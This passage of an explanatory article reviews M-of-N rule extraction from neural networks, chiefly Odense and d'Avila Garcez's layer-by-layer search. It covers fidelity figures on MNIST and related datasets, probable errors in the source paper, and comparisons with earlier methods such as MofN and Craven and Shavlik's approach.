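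They illustrate the trade-off with a unit from the first layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The unit takes a 5 × 5 patch of pixels as input. With no penalty, the best rule is a 5-of-13 rule. A mild penalty changes it to a 3-of-4 rule, and a heavy one leaves a single condition. The unit has no name, but its inputs are pixels, so they can instead show each rule as a picture, with white for pixels that should be on, black for those that should be off, and grey for those the rule ignores.

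The paper gives the errors of these three rules as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the percent signs are probably a mistake, and the true figures are probably 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. Elsewhere, the text gives the average error in one network's final layer as 0.013%, while a table gives 98.7% agreement for a similar layer, which is an error of 0.013 as a proportion. The complexity penalties are also evidence of a mistake. The three rules have complexities of about 0.49, 0.14 and 0, so if the errors were as small as printed, any penalty β above 0.0063 would have selected the single condition. The smallest penalty in the paper's tables is 0.1.

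Even a perfect rule for this unit would explain little about the network. The unit's condition has an information gain of 0.015, less than 1 percent of the uncertainty about which of ten kinds of clothing the network will predict, and no other unit tested for that feature had a higher gain.

### How much error each layer leaves

Odense and d'Avila Garcez first compared their search with CORELS, a program that finds the best possible list of rules within set limits. On small networks trained on car ratings and on the location of proteins in *E. coli*, M-of-N rules matched the units 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points less often than CORELS's rules of similar complexity. Restricting the search to M-of-N rules therefore reduced fidelity slightly.

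They also trained a network with 25 hidden units on the promoter data, without starting rules. CORELS ran out of memory, but the M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds, and its rules agreed with the hidden units on 89 percent of 10,000 synthetic sequences. We can't compare this directly with the 99 percent that Towell and Shavlik reported for MofN on promoters, because their figure is for final answers on training examples. Still, the 89 percent result suggests that rules for unnamed hidden units can miss a good deal of what the units do, even in a small network.

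The main test used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three networks with the same layout: two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units, and a final layer with one unit for each digit. One network used ReLU units in the convolutional layers and another used hyperbolic tangent units. The third network's first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, before the network was trained to classify digits.

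In the first two networks, the third layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because its units have many inputs that are each too weak to belong in a rule but together have a significant effect. Towell and Shavlik had described the same problem with low-weight links. In their networks, those links were added to a set of high-weight links that came from the starting rules. A layer trained from random weights may have no comparable set of high-weight links.

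The lowest error in each layer was about the same for ReLU and hyperbolic tangent units, but in the first three layers, rules for the hyperbolic tangent network could be made much shorter before the error rose. Hyperbolic tangent units level off at −1 and 1, so many of their activations are close to one of those values. This is nearly the on-or-off behaviour that MofN assumes, and it may leave fewer inputs that have only a slight effect.

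The autoencoder's layers followed another pattern. In its second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.144 had an error of 6.1 percent, slightly better than the hyperbolic tangent network's 6.6 percent at 0.18. With much shorter rules the order reversed, at 9.6 percent against 8.4. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to describe than the other networks' third layers, but no rules of any complexity described its final layer accurately. (The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the networks whose final layer is easy to explain, which doesn't fit this result.)

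The best results came from the final layers of the ordinary convolutional networks. Here are the figures for three datasets, including one of photographs of faces:

| Dataset | Agreement, no penalty | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

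For a unit with 128 inputs, as in the MNIST network, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to a rule like "at least 45 of 90", and 0.06 to one like "at least 3 of 9". The penalty makes the rules about ten times shorter and lowers agreement by less than one percentage point.

These percentages make the rules look better than they are, because each output unit stands for one digit and only about a tenth of the images show that digit. The rule "always false" would agree with the unit about 90 percent of the time. The extracted rules reduce the disagreement from about 10 percent to 1.3 percent, which is still a large improvement. But 1.3 percent is an average over ten units. If their disagreements all fell on different images, 13 percent of images would have a rule that disagrees with its unit.

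Odense and d'Avila Garcez also ran a small test on 1,000 images of digits, which they had altered slightly to mislead the network. The network misclassified all of them. When they replaced its final layer with M-of-N rules of the maximum complexity, the modified network classified 376 correctly. They took this as a sign that rules may be more robust to such attacks, and planned to investigate further.

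The rules were much less faithful to the network on the altered images, even though these looked almost the same as the ordinary ones. They agreed with the network's output units on more than 99 percent of ordinary images, but gave a different answer from the network on at least 37.6 percent of the altered ones.

### What each method needs, and where the approach stands

The four approaches differ most in whether they can describe a network that somebody has already trained:

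| Method | What changes | Can describe an existing network |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weight-sharing with MofN | Training | No |
| Weight templates | How a unit's weights become a rule | Yes, if its units are nearly on or off |
| MofN3 | The network itself, and pruning | No |
| Layer-by-layer search | How conditions are defined and rules are chosen | Yes |

Soft weight-sharing and MofN3, the two methods marked "no" in the table, make extraction easier by training a network that is already close to a set of rules. The other two take the network as it is, and both lost noticeable fidelity where a unit's behaviour depended on many small weights. No method in the table avoids the trade-off, but the first two move it into training, where it changes the network instead of making the rules disagree with it.

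The layer-by-layer rules also can't be chained from the image to the answer, because the same unit can have one cut-off when a rule explains it and others when it helps to explain different units. The rules for the second layer might define "unit 5 is above 0.2", while a rule for the third layer uses "unit 5 is above 0.7". MofN's rules can be chained because minus-35 means the same thing in the rule that defines it and in the rule that uses it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the network's real activations as the inputs to each layer, so errors in the rules for one layer don't carry over to the next. They note that choosing a single cut-off for each unit would allow chaining, but errors would then build up from layer to layer.

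In a 1994 paper, Craven and Shavlik avoided hidden units altogether by treating rule extraction as a learning problem. Their program makes up inputs, has the network classify them, and learns conjunctions or M-of-N rules from the results. They found this more efficient than methods that search for rules. It doesn't need groups of weights, on-or-off units or names, and they later used the same idea to extract trees from ordinary networks. But it describes only the network's outputs, so a biologist can't use it to find out whether a hidden unit has learned a better definition of minus-35.

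M-of-N extraction is now mainly part of the field's history. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extraction methods of all kinds. It dates the first method to 1988 and reports that many more followed in the 1990s, after which research declined before recovering in recent years. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez wrote that M-of-N rules in particular had been forgotten. Based on their own results, they suggested extracting rules only from the final layer and explaining the hidden units in those rules by other means, such as highlighting the parts of an image that activate them.

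More recent work takes up neighbouring problems, such as checking extracted rules and learning M-of-N checklists directly from data.
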